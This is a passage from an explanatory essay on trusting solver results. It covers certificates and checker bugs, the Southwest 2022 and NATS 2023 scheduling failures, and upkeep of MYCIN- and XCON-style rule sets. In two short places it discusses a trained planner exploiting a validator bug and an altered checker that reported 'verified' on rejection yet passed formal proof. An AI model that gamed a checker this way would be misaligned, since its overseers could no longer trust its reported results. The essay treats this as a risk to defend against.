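| ns1866531 | 0 | 10 |
| aim-200 | no solution | 200 |
| alu10_1 | 86, or no solution if the variables and constraints are in a different order | no solution |

Wrong decisions were very rare even in the difficult set, at about 0.005% of the total. But in bernd2, four wrong decisions out of about 31,000 made the best cost appear to be a tenth of its true value. Reducing the tolerance to 0.000000001 corrected some answers, but it lengthened the searches and created a new error in at least one problem.

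Problems chosen for their difficulty can't show how common these errors are in business. Commercial solvers usually stop when an answer is within 0.0001% to 0.01% of the best possible value, and most firms' data are less accurate than that. Exactness matters more in chip verification, some auctions and mathematical proofs, where an answer that slightly violates a constraint can be useless.

Fortunately, many inexact answers are easy to turn into exact proofs. In the linear program above, suppose a rounding error changes the first multiplier from 2 to 1.999999. The weighted sum then gives:

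2.999999x + 1.999999y ≤ 10.999996

This falls short of the objective by 0.000001x + 0.000001y. Since x is at most 3 and y at most 4, the shortfall is at most 0.000007, so 3x + 2y can't exceed 11.000003. This limit is slightly looser than 11, but it is certain to hold. With corrections like this, Hoen and Gleixner confirmed 94% of the decisions on the easy problems and 99.7% on the difficult ones without using slower exact methods.

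SCIP 10, released in November 2025, has an exact mode that combines such corrections with exact arithmetic where necessary, and it can write VIPR certificates. Hojny and colleagues tested it on a standard collection of problems, with three runs per problem and a two-hour limit. The exact mode solved 161 runs, compared with 342 for ordinary SCIP, and was about ten times slower. Part of the gap comes from features that don't yet have an exact version, since ordinary SCIP solved only 235 runs with those features switched off.

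### Mistakes in solvers and checkers

Solvers also contain ordinary programming errors. Researchers look for them by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025) used language models to write the input generators for three SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to numbers and other kinds of data. It reported 45 bugs, and the solvers' developers confirmed 43. Most were crashes, which are obvious, but four were soundness bugs, in which a solver wrongly reports that a problem has or lacks a solution.

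Philipp found a simple problem that Z3, a widely used SMT solver, got wrong. The task was to find a set B that contains 0, uses only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and has four members when combined with itself. The set of all four numbers works, but Z3 reported that no solution exists. Philipp also found a case in which clasp, a solver for logical rules, reported a solution as optimal when it could find a better one under a different setting. In planning, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) showed in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed.

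The checkers have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that the plan validator VAL could confuse two different facts, (P OA OB) and (P O AOB), as if it ignored the spaces between names. VAL could therefore approve an invalid plan, in which an action requires the first fact but only the second is true. It also crashed on 111 problems from planning competitions. Another validator, INVAL, never finished on some inputs.

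No competition problem triggered the mix-up in VAL, and ordinary names are unlikely to trigger it. The bug would matter more with a planner trained to produce plans that VAL accepts, because training could reward a plan that exploits the bug.

Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL, so a person can review it more easily. The validator was about as fast as VAL and much faster than INVAL.

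Checkers for solvers' proofs have similar faults. Certificates offer little protection if the checker accepts invalid ones, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes a forged certificate that the standard VIPR checker declared valid. Philipp found that lrat-check, a checker for LRAT proofs, accepted a "proof" that asserted a contradiction without justifying it. Another checker, drat-trim, read −010 as −8 because it interpreted the leading zero as marking a base-8 number, so it treated two clauses about different variables as contradictory. Formally verified checkers rejected all the bad proofs in Philipp's tests.

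### How widely solvers produce certificates

Competitions did much to make proof logging normal for SAT solvers. The main track of the SAT Competition has required proofs for about a decade, according to *The Refutation Gap* (2026). Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, one wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver. *SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reported no wrong certificates, although the checkers ran out of time on some proofs.

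Practice is less consistent for optimization. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), for problems with linear constraints on 0/1 variables, had 57 solver entries in its main optimization track but only eight in the tracks that require certificates. Some teams entered the same solver with and without proof logging, which gives a rough idea of the cost. These are the numbers of problems each solved, out of 585:

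| Solver | Without logging | With logging | Proof confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| Exact | 311 | 297 | 262 |
| Sat4j (resolution version) | 153 | 152 | 149 |

Writing proofs barely reduced RoundingSat's performance. The checker left 35 of Exact's answers unconfirmed, which under the Pseudo-Boolean Competition rules means that it could not finish checking them, not that it found a mistake. The overall winner, Local-PB, solved 369 problems but produced no certificates, so a user has to choose between more answers and better-supported ones. The organizers warn that some uncertified answers "should be taken with caution".

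Certificates are rarer elsewhere. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) calls proof logging "relatively uncommon" in MaxSAT, an optimization version of satisfiability. The rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) include a track that checks solutions but none that checks proofs. Hojny and colleagues note that almost all integer programming solvers still use inexact arithmetic and therefore can't produce certificates that others can verify. A firm that buys a scheduling or routing system today will probably get a plan it can check against its constraints, but no proof that the plan is the cheapest.

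### Proof size and checking time

A certificate can be very large because it records many of the solver's steps, and there may be millions of them. The solvers in the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition wrote more than 5 terabytes of proofs, of which 700 gigabytes belonged to finished answers. The organizers had to write a file system that compressed the proofs as they arrived. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest single proofs at recent SAT competitions are approaching a terabyte.

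*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking a proof usually takes about as long as solving the problem, though LRAT proofs are much faster to check. The competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds and checkers 45,000, and counted a problem as unsolved if the check ran out of time. A formally verified checker can also be fast. On large LRAT proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, Philipp's verified checker was as fast as a fast unverified one.

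A checker can also run alongside the solver, which avoids storing the whole proof. SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe, describes a version of its parallel SAT solver that does this in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). That version was "significantly weaker overall" than the group's fastest, though it also used a different underlying solver. In *FMCAD'26* (2026), the group reports that a formally verified checker adds less than 20% to the running time of a system that already checks proofs as it runs.

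### What users still have to trust

A certificate removes the solver's search from the trusted base, the set of parts that a guarantee depends on. The search is often the largest and most complicated part, but the trusted base still includes the code that reads the files, the checker and the code that reports the result. For example, the correctness proof for Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator doesn't cover the program that reads the PDDL.

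Philipp tried to make this base as small as possible for a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. A person reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code. The agents built two separate checkers for most kinds of certificate, so most false certificates would have to get past both. But in one test, an altered checker that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate still passed formal verification, because the proof covered the checking but not the choice of message. The project then extended the proof to cover that choice.

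A certificate can also leave out steps that the solver takes before the search. SCIP simplifies a problem before solving it, and its VIPR certificate covers only the simplified problem. SCIP separately confirms that the final answer is feasible in the original problem, but if the simplification wrongly removed a better answer, checking the certificate would not detect the error. Solvers for logical rules often begin by expanding each general rule into a copy for every relevant object, and *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) works toward certifying that step.

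A proof may be valid for a different problem from the one the user posed. Philipp describes an SMT solver called Sundance that ignored commands to withdraw earlier assumptions, so it found a contradiction using an assumption that no longer applied. A verified checker accepted the proof because the problem Sundance had passed on really was contradictory. To catch this, the checker has to read the user's original file instead of the solver's version.

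A checker that compares the answer with the original file can't catch a mistake in that file. Suppose the person who wrote the linear program above meant to maximize 2x + 3y but swapped the two profits. The certificate for x = 3 and y = 1 still passes the check, since 3x + 2y still can't exceed 11. But that answer earns only 9 under the intended objective, while x = 0 and y = 4 would earn 12. The checker never receives the intended objective, so neither exact arithmetic nor a second checker would help.

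The same limit applies when AI writes the model. *RPX* (2026) certifies that an integer program rewritten by an AI agent is related to the original program as claimed, so a firm can use a faster version without trusting the agent. It does not certify the translation from ordinary language into the original program, which needs separate validation. In Louisville, a certificate could have proved that no plan within the routing firm's constraints used fewer buses, but those constraints would still have allowed only 30 seconds per stop.

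## When schedules break down in operation

A certificate can prove that a schedule is the cheapest one for the data the solver received, but bad weather, late crews and broken equipment can still disrupt it. Two of the best-documented breakdowns happened in aviation. Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights in December 2022 after it lost track of its crews. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control. Both organizations had performed well in normal operation, and both had a manual fallback that could handle only a small part of the work.

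### What a schedule needs after it is computed

To repair its schedule, an airline needs to know where its aircraft and crews are now, and it has to compute a new plan before that information goes out of date. If separate programs plan for aircraft and crews, the two plans have to be compatible. If the software can't handle the disruption, people have to be able to do enough of the work by hand.

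Time matters because unprocessed changes create more changes. A crew with no updated assignment misses its next flight, much as one late bus run in Louisville delayed the next. Suppose that after a storm, 20 new crew changes arrive each hour, schedulers can process 30, and each hour one in twenty of the changes still waiting causes another. With B changes waiting, the backlog grows each hour by:

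20 + B/20 − 30

With 100 changes waiting, the backlog shrinks by 5 an hour. With 300 waiting, it grows by 5 an hour, even though the storm is over and the schedulers are handling changes faster than new ones arrive from outside. The tipping point is 200 waiting changes. Cancelling flights in advance, so that only 5 new changes arrive from outside each hour, raises it to 500.

### Two optimizers at Southwest

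Southwest used a program called Baker to reroute aircraft and passengers, and another, which employees called SkySolver, to assign crews. Its dispatchers set out to build Baker because working out a single solution could take hours, according to Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*. SkySolver was a GE Aerospace product that other airlines also used.

The most detailed account of how Baker and SkySolver worked together is *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023), testimony to a US Senate committee by Casey Murray, president of the Southwest pilots' union. The union is an interested party, since it negotiates pilots' contracts with Southwest and had criticized the airline's management for years. Murray says that Baker took little account of crews, and that SkySolver's separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants could contradict Baker's plan.

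Two optimizers can each find the best answer to their own problem and still produce an unusable plan. Suppose an airline has two ways to reroute its aircraft. The first delays 200 passengers but includes a flight that no crew can legally reach in time. The second delays 260 passengers and has a crew for every flight. An optimizer that considers only aircraft and passengers chooses the first plan. The crew optimizer then can't staff one of the flights, and the airline cancels a flight it could have flown under the second plan.

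### Southwest, 21–30 December 2022

A severe winter storm reached Denver, Southwest's largest station, on 21 December. Southwest's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson (2023), testified at the same hearing that the airline cancelled almost every Denver flight from that evening until the morning of 23 December. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second-largest station, from midday on 22 December until the end of the next day. A quarter of Southwest's flight crews start work at these two airports, usually on three-day trips around the country. A crew that could not leave Denver therefore left flights in other cities without a crew for days afterward.

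Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. This time conditions were worse than forecast and communication between its operations teams deteriorated, so it cancelled many flights at the last minute. On 22 December, according to Murray, schedulers had already planned for the next day's crew limits when new cancellations forced them to start again.

SkySolver could assign crews only to future flights. Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here*, an airline blogger's account of a briefing by chief executive Bob Jordan, explains that staff had to resolve past disruptions by hand before the program could use the data. Suppose the records show a pilot landing in Phoenix at noon, but the flight never left Denver. If the program assigns that pilot to a two o'clock departure from Phoenix, that departure will have no pilot. Engineers call outdated records like these stale state.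 At Southwest, new cancellations made records wrong faster than staff could correct them. Jordan told Axios, in *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation* (2023), that the technology had to solve problems "already in the past".

Fortune (2022) reported that by Christmas Day the weather was improving and other airlines were recovering, but hundreds of Southwest flights were still waiting for crews. Murray says the crew schedulers told dispatchers they couldn't handle any more inquiries, and crews spent hours on hold trying to reach the schedulers.

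The union's figures suggest that Southwest had enough pilots but in the wrong places. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews. One pilot spent five days at work without an assignment to fly. Murray adds that very few cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer. This is weaker evidence because the records were faulty, and pilots assigned to a flight may not have been at the right airport.

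In AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown*, Jordan recalls going into 26 December with a good plan, then learning that morning that staff had not been able to clear the earlier problems. Southwest then decided to reset. Southwest Airlines (2023) reports that it cut its schedule from a holiday peak of about 4,000 flights a day to about 1,500, starting on 27 December. It had to keep some flights running to get crews where they were needed. It also trained more than 100 employees from other departments to correct crew records by hand. The full schedule resumed on 30 December.

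Murray objects that the airline made these cuts "with an axe" and so separated more crews from their aircraft. That may be true, but the reset worked within three days, after several days of smaller repairs had failed. In the invented example above, cutting flights and adding staff both raise the tipping point, and an airline that acts before the backlog is large can cut fewer flights.

### Weather, software or management?

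The collapse stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). Only $35 million of the $140 million penalty was payable to the Treasury. Southwest received credit for the rest, $72 million for setting up a $90 million voucher scheme for future passengers and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given out. It separately paid more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. In *Southwest Airlines* (2025), the department replaced the last $11 million of the cash payment with a credit for investment in the airline's operations centre.

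The settlement doesn't establish what caused the collapse. The violations concerned customer service, flight notifications and refunds, and the department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding.

Southwest says the weather came first and disrupted its network of crews and aircraft until the software could no longer help. Watterson told the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) that the root cause was a lack of resilience in winter operations, including too little deicing equipment, though he agreed that other airlines had handled the weather. Murray also blames poor storm preparation, along with outdated crew scheduling and years of ignored warnings. He says other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble.

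If so, the crew software can't be the whole explanation. Southwest says its vendor has since developed a way for it and other airlines to work through a backlog of broken crew schedules, and a spokesperson told Cranky Flier that the update had not been available before. So other airlines probably got through the storm without this feature because they never fell so far behind. Some of that may have been luck. Cranky Flier points out that strong crosswinds were a bigger problem for Midway's runways than for O'Hare's, where United has its Chicago hub.

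But Southwest had a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations, according to Murray. Deicing trucks would not have prevented those cancellations. Watterson himself wrote to staff on 26 December 2022 that aircraft were available but the technology could not match crews to them. The most likely explanation is that weather created the backlog, and weak crew recovery turned a storm of two or three days into a collapse of more than a week. Such a collapse can also start without bad weather. Fortune (2024) compares Southwest's collapse with Delta's mass cancellations in July 2024, which began with a faulty software update.

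### A valid flight plan stops the UK system

The UK failure began with a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the airline's flight plan met every international requirement. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added waypoints (named positions along the route), as it normally does. It then sent the plan to NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace.

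A program at NATS extracts the UK part of each route for air traffic controllers. It correctly found where the flight would enter UK airspace, and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan:

| Possible exit point | In the original plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol had added it | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL, for Deauville in France | The code was, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota | Accepted |

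The aircraft would pass Devil's Lake long before it reached Britain, so in the program's version of the route, the flight left UK airspace before entering it. Since this was impossible, the program shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down for the same reason. All of this took about 20 seconds.

The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran the same software. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and its backup. Suppose each of two systems has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, both fail on about one day in a million. If instead one failure in ten comes from a shared fault, both fail on about one day in 10,000.

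In a design document, NATS had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when it wrote the code. A backup written by a different team might well have included it. NATS uses different software in its backups for radio and radar, but says cost is the main obstacle to doing so in its other systems. Neither company knew of any air traffic provider that uses different backup software for flight plans.

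### Stale data and a slow fallback

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 for the software at busy times. The controllers' system also held data for the next four hours of flights, but aircraft change their speed, route and altitude, and staff had to enter those changes by hand too. NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes to keep up with. In its internal investigation, NATS found that some of its staff had expected closer to four hours before any effect on flights.

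NATS also had to limit traffic well before the data ran out, because it can't hold back aircraft that are already flying or that depart from outside the European region. The limits tightened as the data got worse:

| In force from | Flights allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |

Restarting the software didn't help. A separate messaging system kept each flight plan in a queue until the software confirmed that it had processed the plan. The software shut down before it could do so for the faulty plan, so the messaging system sent that plan again at every restart. As with the Remote Agent's deadlock, the engineers had to understand how two processes interacted. They did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27,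 and NATS lifted the last limits at 18:03.

The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. Airlines took days to recover because, as at Southwest, aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

### Was it right to stop?

The shutdown kept false data from reaching controllers, and NATS reported no safety incidents from the failure. NATS argues that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The manufacturer adds that setting one message aside could corrupt later messages that amend it.

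The panel was not persuaded and concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the faulty plan. NATS had already conceded in its preliminary report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that "a better way" would have been to identify and remove the message.

The best evidence for the panel's view emerged after it had finished its main report. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the faulty plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the others. The manufacturer had largely rewritten the program in 2021 and left out the check that made this possible. NATS had not known that the check existed. Partial service was therefore practical, at least for this kind of error. NATS's concern about widespread faults is reasonable, but a limit on how many plans the software sets aside could address much of it. For example,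 the software could set aside a single impossible plan, hold any later messages about that flight, and shut down only if it found several such plans within a few minutes.

NATS and the manufacturer both say that testing could not reasonably have found such a rare combination of conditions, and point out that the software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering it. But by the same reasoning as for the Remote Agent's ground tests, that record is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 5 million, or one failure every 20 months at about 3 million plans a year. That rate is too high when one bad input can stop everything. The true rate could be even higher, because many of those plans went through the software before it was rewritten in 2021.

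### Practices that can be tested

Tests need to reproduce the scale of a real disruption. Southwest completed 99.1% of its flights earlier in the quarter, before the storm, but that was little evidence of how it would cope with losing two of its largest crew bases at once. A better test would replay the cancellations of 21–26 December and measure whether the backlog of crew changes shrinks. The test should include staff as well as software, and Murray asked for full-scale simulations with frontline workers. Watterson told senators that Southwest's crew software upgrade had gone through two rounds in a test system before its planned launch in February 2023.

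Outdated inputs are easier to detect than to correct. A scheduling program can record when each crew's position was last confirmed and reject records that are too old. Testers can check this by feeding it outdated records. Southwest has added the number of crew schedules with gaps to its warning dashboard and set criteria for when to escalate a problem. An agent that reads a calendar or a stock level and acts on it an hour later needs the same kind of check on the age of its data.

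Switching off the primary system tests whether the backup can handle a hardware failure. To find causes that would make both systems fail, testers also have to give both the same difficult input. An agent developer who uses a second copy of a language model to check the first should also test both copies on the same difficult input, since they are likely to share many errors. To test whether a system can maintain partial service, a tester can put one impossible flight plan among a thousand and see whether the system still processes the other 999. The Civil Aviation Authority has said it will work with NATS to make sure the system keeps running after errors that nobody has specified in advance.

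A manual fallback with enough capacity can be too expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months. Even if the extra staff prevented the entire cost of a failure like this one, they would pay for themselves only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expects so much manual entry to introduce more errors, and the panel agreed that the expense wasn't justified.

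Rehearsals cost much less, and the panel recommended that the whole industry hold them regularly. It thought realistic testing would have shown that NATS's telephone conference system could not handle all the airlines and airports that needed information. A rehearsal on a public holiday might also have shown that the engineer qualified to do a full restart was at home, about an hour and a half from the building.

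## Expert systems and the upkeep of large rule sets

The UK flight-plan failure became worse because a rewrite had removed a check that NATS did not know existed. Expert systems constantly face the same risk because people add and change rules throughout their use. Each rule may be easy to read, but its effect depends on the other rules. Detailed records of this problem exist for two early systems, MYCIN and XCON. Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud later applied a few bad rules to tens of thousands of people.

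### How MYCIN reasoned and explained itself

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to weigh incomplete evidence. It had about 450 rules, 1,000 facts in tables and a list of 120 organisms. It chained backward from the question of what to treat, prompting the doctor for facts when a rule required them.

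Rules carried a certainty factor, a number for how much the evidence strengthens a conclusion. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the project's own history, gives this approximation for favourable evidence:

(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence e, and P(h | e) is its probability afterward. Evidence that raises the probability from 20% to 60% closes half the gap to certainty, so its factor is 0.5.

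When two rules supported the same organism, MYCIN multiplied the second rule's certainty factor by the difference between the first factor and 1, then added the result to the first. Two rules with factors of 0.1 therefore gave 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. MYCIN ignored conclusions below 0.2 to avoid asking too many questions, but a third such rule would raise the total to 0.27 and put the organism on the list of possible causes. Nobody could predict the effect of a new rule without knowing which others supported the same conclusion. The team eventually made one person, the "czar", responsible for keeping the rules consistent.

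When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY to see the rule that prompted it. In the airline example from the first section, the engine needs grounds to allow a cancellation (rule 4). To establish grounds (rule 3), it needs to know whether insurance covers the customer's reason (rule 2), so it asks for the reason. A user who types WHY at that point sees rule 2, and typing it again brings up rule 3, then rule 4. Another command, HOW, displayed the rules that had established a fact. To answer both commands, MYCIN needed only a record of the rules it had used.

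The system could not justify its rules. A rule based on a cause, such as a drug's effect on hearing, had the same form as one based on a chance pattern in a single hospital's records, so a reader couldn't tell which would hold elsewhere. The team never published the rules for doctors and students to read, because the rules left out so much of the reasoning behind them that they were "not readable as text".

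### A blinded comparison with doctors

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN and to eight people at Stanford. They added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them.

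| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
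| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, so the safest conclusion is that it was about as good as a specialist on these cases. The study's statistical test indicates a difference somewhere among the ten prescribers, but the student's low score could account for much of it.

The scores also reflect how much experts disagree. In all three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of these cases, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin alone, while the other four wanted a second drug and rejected MYCIN's choice. The patients' own doctors never missed an organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN also covered every organism, but prescribed more selectively.

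Ten cases is a very small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. MYCIN also received a complete written summary of each patient, so the study tested the program's reasoning but not whether a busy doctor would enter the right facts.

### Why MYCIN never entered routine care

The team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the infection rules in 1978. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions per consultation, and the number rose as the team added rules. They could not enter an important fact until the program prompted for it, and they had to retype data that other computers in the same building already held. The program ran only on expensive research computers, an expense that was hard to justify for advice on two kinds of infection.

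The doctors the team worked with every day at a teaching hospital either did not need or did not want the help. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it "naive" to have assumed that a real need and a good program would be enough.

MYCIN also had gaps that a doctor would find absurd. One of its rules stated that male patients are not pregnant. But when the computer scientist John McCarthy entered amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, as the source of a male patient's sample, MYCIN accepted the answer. The program could not infer what its developers had considered too obvious to write down, just as an optimizer cannot infer a missing constraint.

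### XCON's growth from 250 rules to 6,200

XCON, originally called R1, did enter routine use. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so almost every order was different. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and decide where about 90 components should go. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he and others at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON to do this work. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) describes the system after seven years of growth.

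| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype, correct on simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Special cases added |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | Corrections and new features added |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

Special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. The experts could rarely list these cases in advance, and usually recalled one only when they saw the program get it wrong. Developers therefore had to add rules gradually, which left duplicates and roundabout methods. The 1980 rewrite removed about 150 rules by cleaning these up, and McDermott expected the program to need further rewrites.

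Before XCON went into use, six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, which the developers fixed. People at Digital then expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, Digital's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders.

The 40% figure may not mean that quality had collapsed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and cases where XCON had been right. Only the first three were XCON's own mistakes, which puts its error rate at about 24% (three-fifths of 40%). The validation test had found 12 mistakes in 50 orders, also 24%. The comparison is rough, since one order can contain several mistakes and orders were becoming more complex. Still, it suggests that fixing those 12 mistakes had barely changed the error rate, because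 new orders kept exposing different ones.

XCON's rules also changed for reasons other than errors. XCON automatically added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a factory manager complained about this, because the factory normally built what it could and asked the customer about the rest. About 50 new rules let XCON configure such orders a second time without the additions.

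If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, about 12 change every working day. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new language, RIME, for its successor. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid their most serious drawback.

### How a new exception disables an old rule

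XCON relied heavily on a principle for choosing between rules. If two rules applied, and one matched all the facts that the other did and more besides, the more specific rule fired first. This makes exceptions easy to add. Suppose a program of this kind has two rules for disk drives:

1. IF a drive has no cabinet, THEN put it in a standard cabinet.
2. IF a drive is in a standard cabinet AND it is a high-power model, THEN add a fan.

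Customers abroad need a cabinet with a different power supply, so a programmer adds an exception to rule 1:

3. IF a drive has no cabinet AND the order is for export, THEN put it in an export cabinet.

| Order | Cabinet | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, ordinary drive | standard, by rule 1 | not needed |
| Domestic, high-power drive | standard, by rule 1 | added by rule 2 |
| Export, ordinary drive | export, by rule 3 | not needed |
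| Export, high-power drive | export, by rule 3 | missing |

Rule 3 overrides rule 1, as the programmer intended. It also disables rule 2 for every export order, because rule 2 applies only to standard cabinets. The program reports no error, and the drive overheats at the customer's site. The programmer had no obvious reason to look at rule 2, which concerns fans. A test with an ordinary export drive would pass, but the all-pairs tests used for the Remote Agent would include an export order with a high-power drive.

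McDermott saw it as a strength that his team could add major features with virtually no change to existing rules. But rule 3 also leaves the text of rule 2 unchanged. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) identifies two underlying problems in large rule sets. The purpose of each rule is usually not stated clearly, and the implicit methods for choosing between rules make the rules' behaviour hard to predict. In the example, rule 2 is about heat, but its condition mentions only a type of cabinet.

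### Automatic checks on rules

A program can search a rule set for some kinds of mistake without running any cases. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, wrote one for ONCOCIN, which advised Stanford doctors on cancer treatment. It looked for four things:

- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
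- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers its cases.
- Missing rules: no rule applies in some situation.

The checker grouped rules that set the same quantity and listed every combination of the facts they used. For example, the dose of one drug depended on whether blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first since significant radiation. These three conditions gave eight combinations. The checker found one pair of conflicting rules, one redundant pair and two combinations with no rule.

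Conflict is the only one of the three kinds of overlap that is always an error. Redundant rules are harmless in a program that stops at the first rule that applies, unless someone corrects one copy and forgets the other. In a program like MYCIN, they cause the same evidence to be counted twice, so two copies of a rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 give a combined factor of 0.84. Some gaps are also harmless because the combination can't occur, such as a patient who is both male and pregnant. An expert therefore has to review the results. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker exposed rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and both the specialists and the programmers found its tables easier to read than a list of rules.

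Later checkers covered more kinds of anomalies. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a program for Lockheed's expert systems that also looked for rules that lead back to themselves and conditions that nothing can satisfy. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, call such anomalies "highly indicative of errors".

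The number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, so 20 facts give more than a million. A more basic limit is that these programs compare rules only with each other, so they can't detect a wrong dose that a specialist enters in a complete and consistent table. University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Subsumption* illustrates a common mistake, leaving out a condition, with a rule that predicts metal fatigue in a structure after more than 10,000 loading cycles. Without that condition, the rule would predict fatigue after a single cycle. A checker can detect the omission only if the rule set also contains a correct, narrower version of the rule.

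The missing fan is a borderline case. Suwa's checker would report that no rule covers a high-power drive in a non-standard cabinet. But it would have reported the same gap before rule 3 existed, when every drive went into a standard cabinet and an expert would have been right to dismiss the report. The report becomes important only after rule 3 is added, and by then people may have learned to ignore it.

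### Hospital alerts that stop working

Rules like MYCIN's eventually reached hospitals, mostly as short alerts inside electronic health records. In 2016, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston described four malfunctions in the hospital's alerts. One alert reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. After another system changed the drug's internal code, nobody updated the rule. The alert stopped working for new prescriptions, and the hospital took more than three years to notice.

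An accidental edit disabled a second alert, about testing children for lead. In the other two cases, a software upgrade set off many unnecessary alerts, and a fault in an outside drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients already taking one. The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 reported at least one such malfunction at their organizations.

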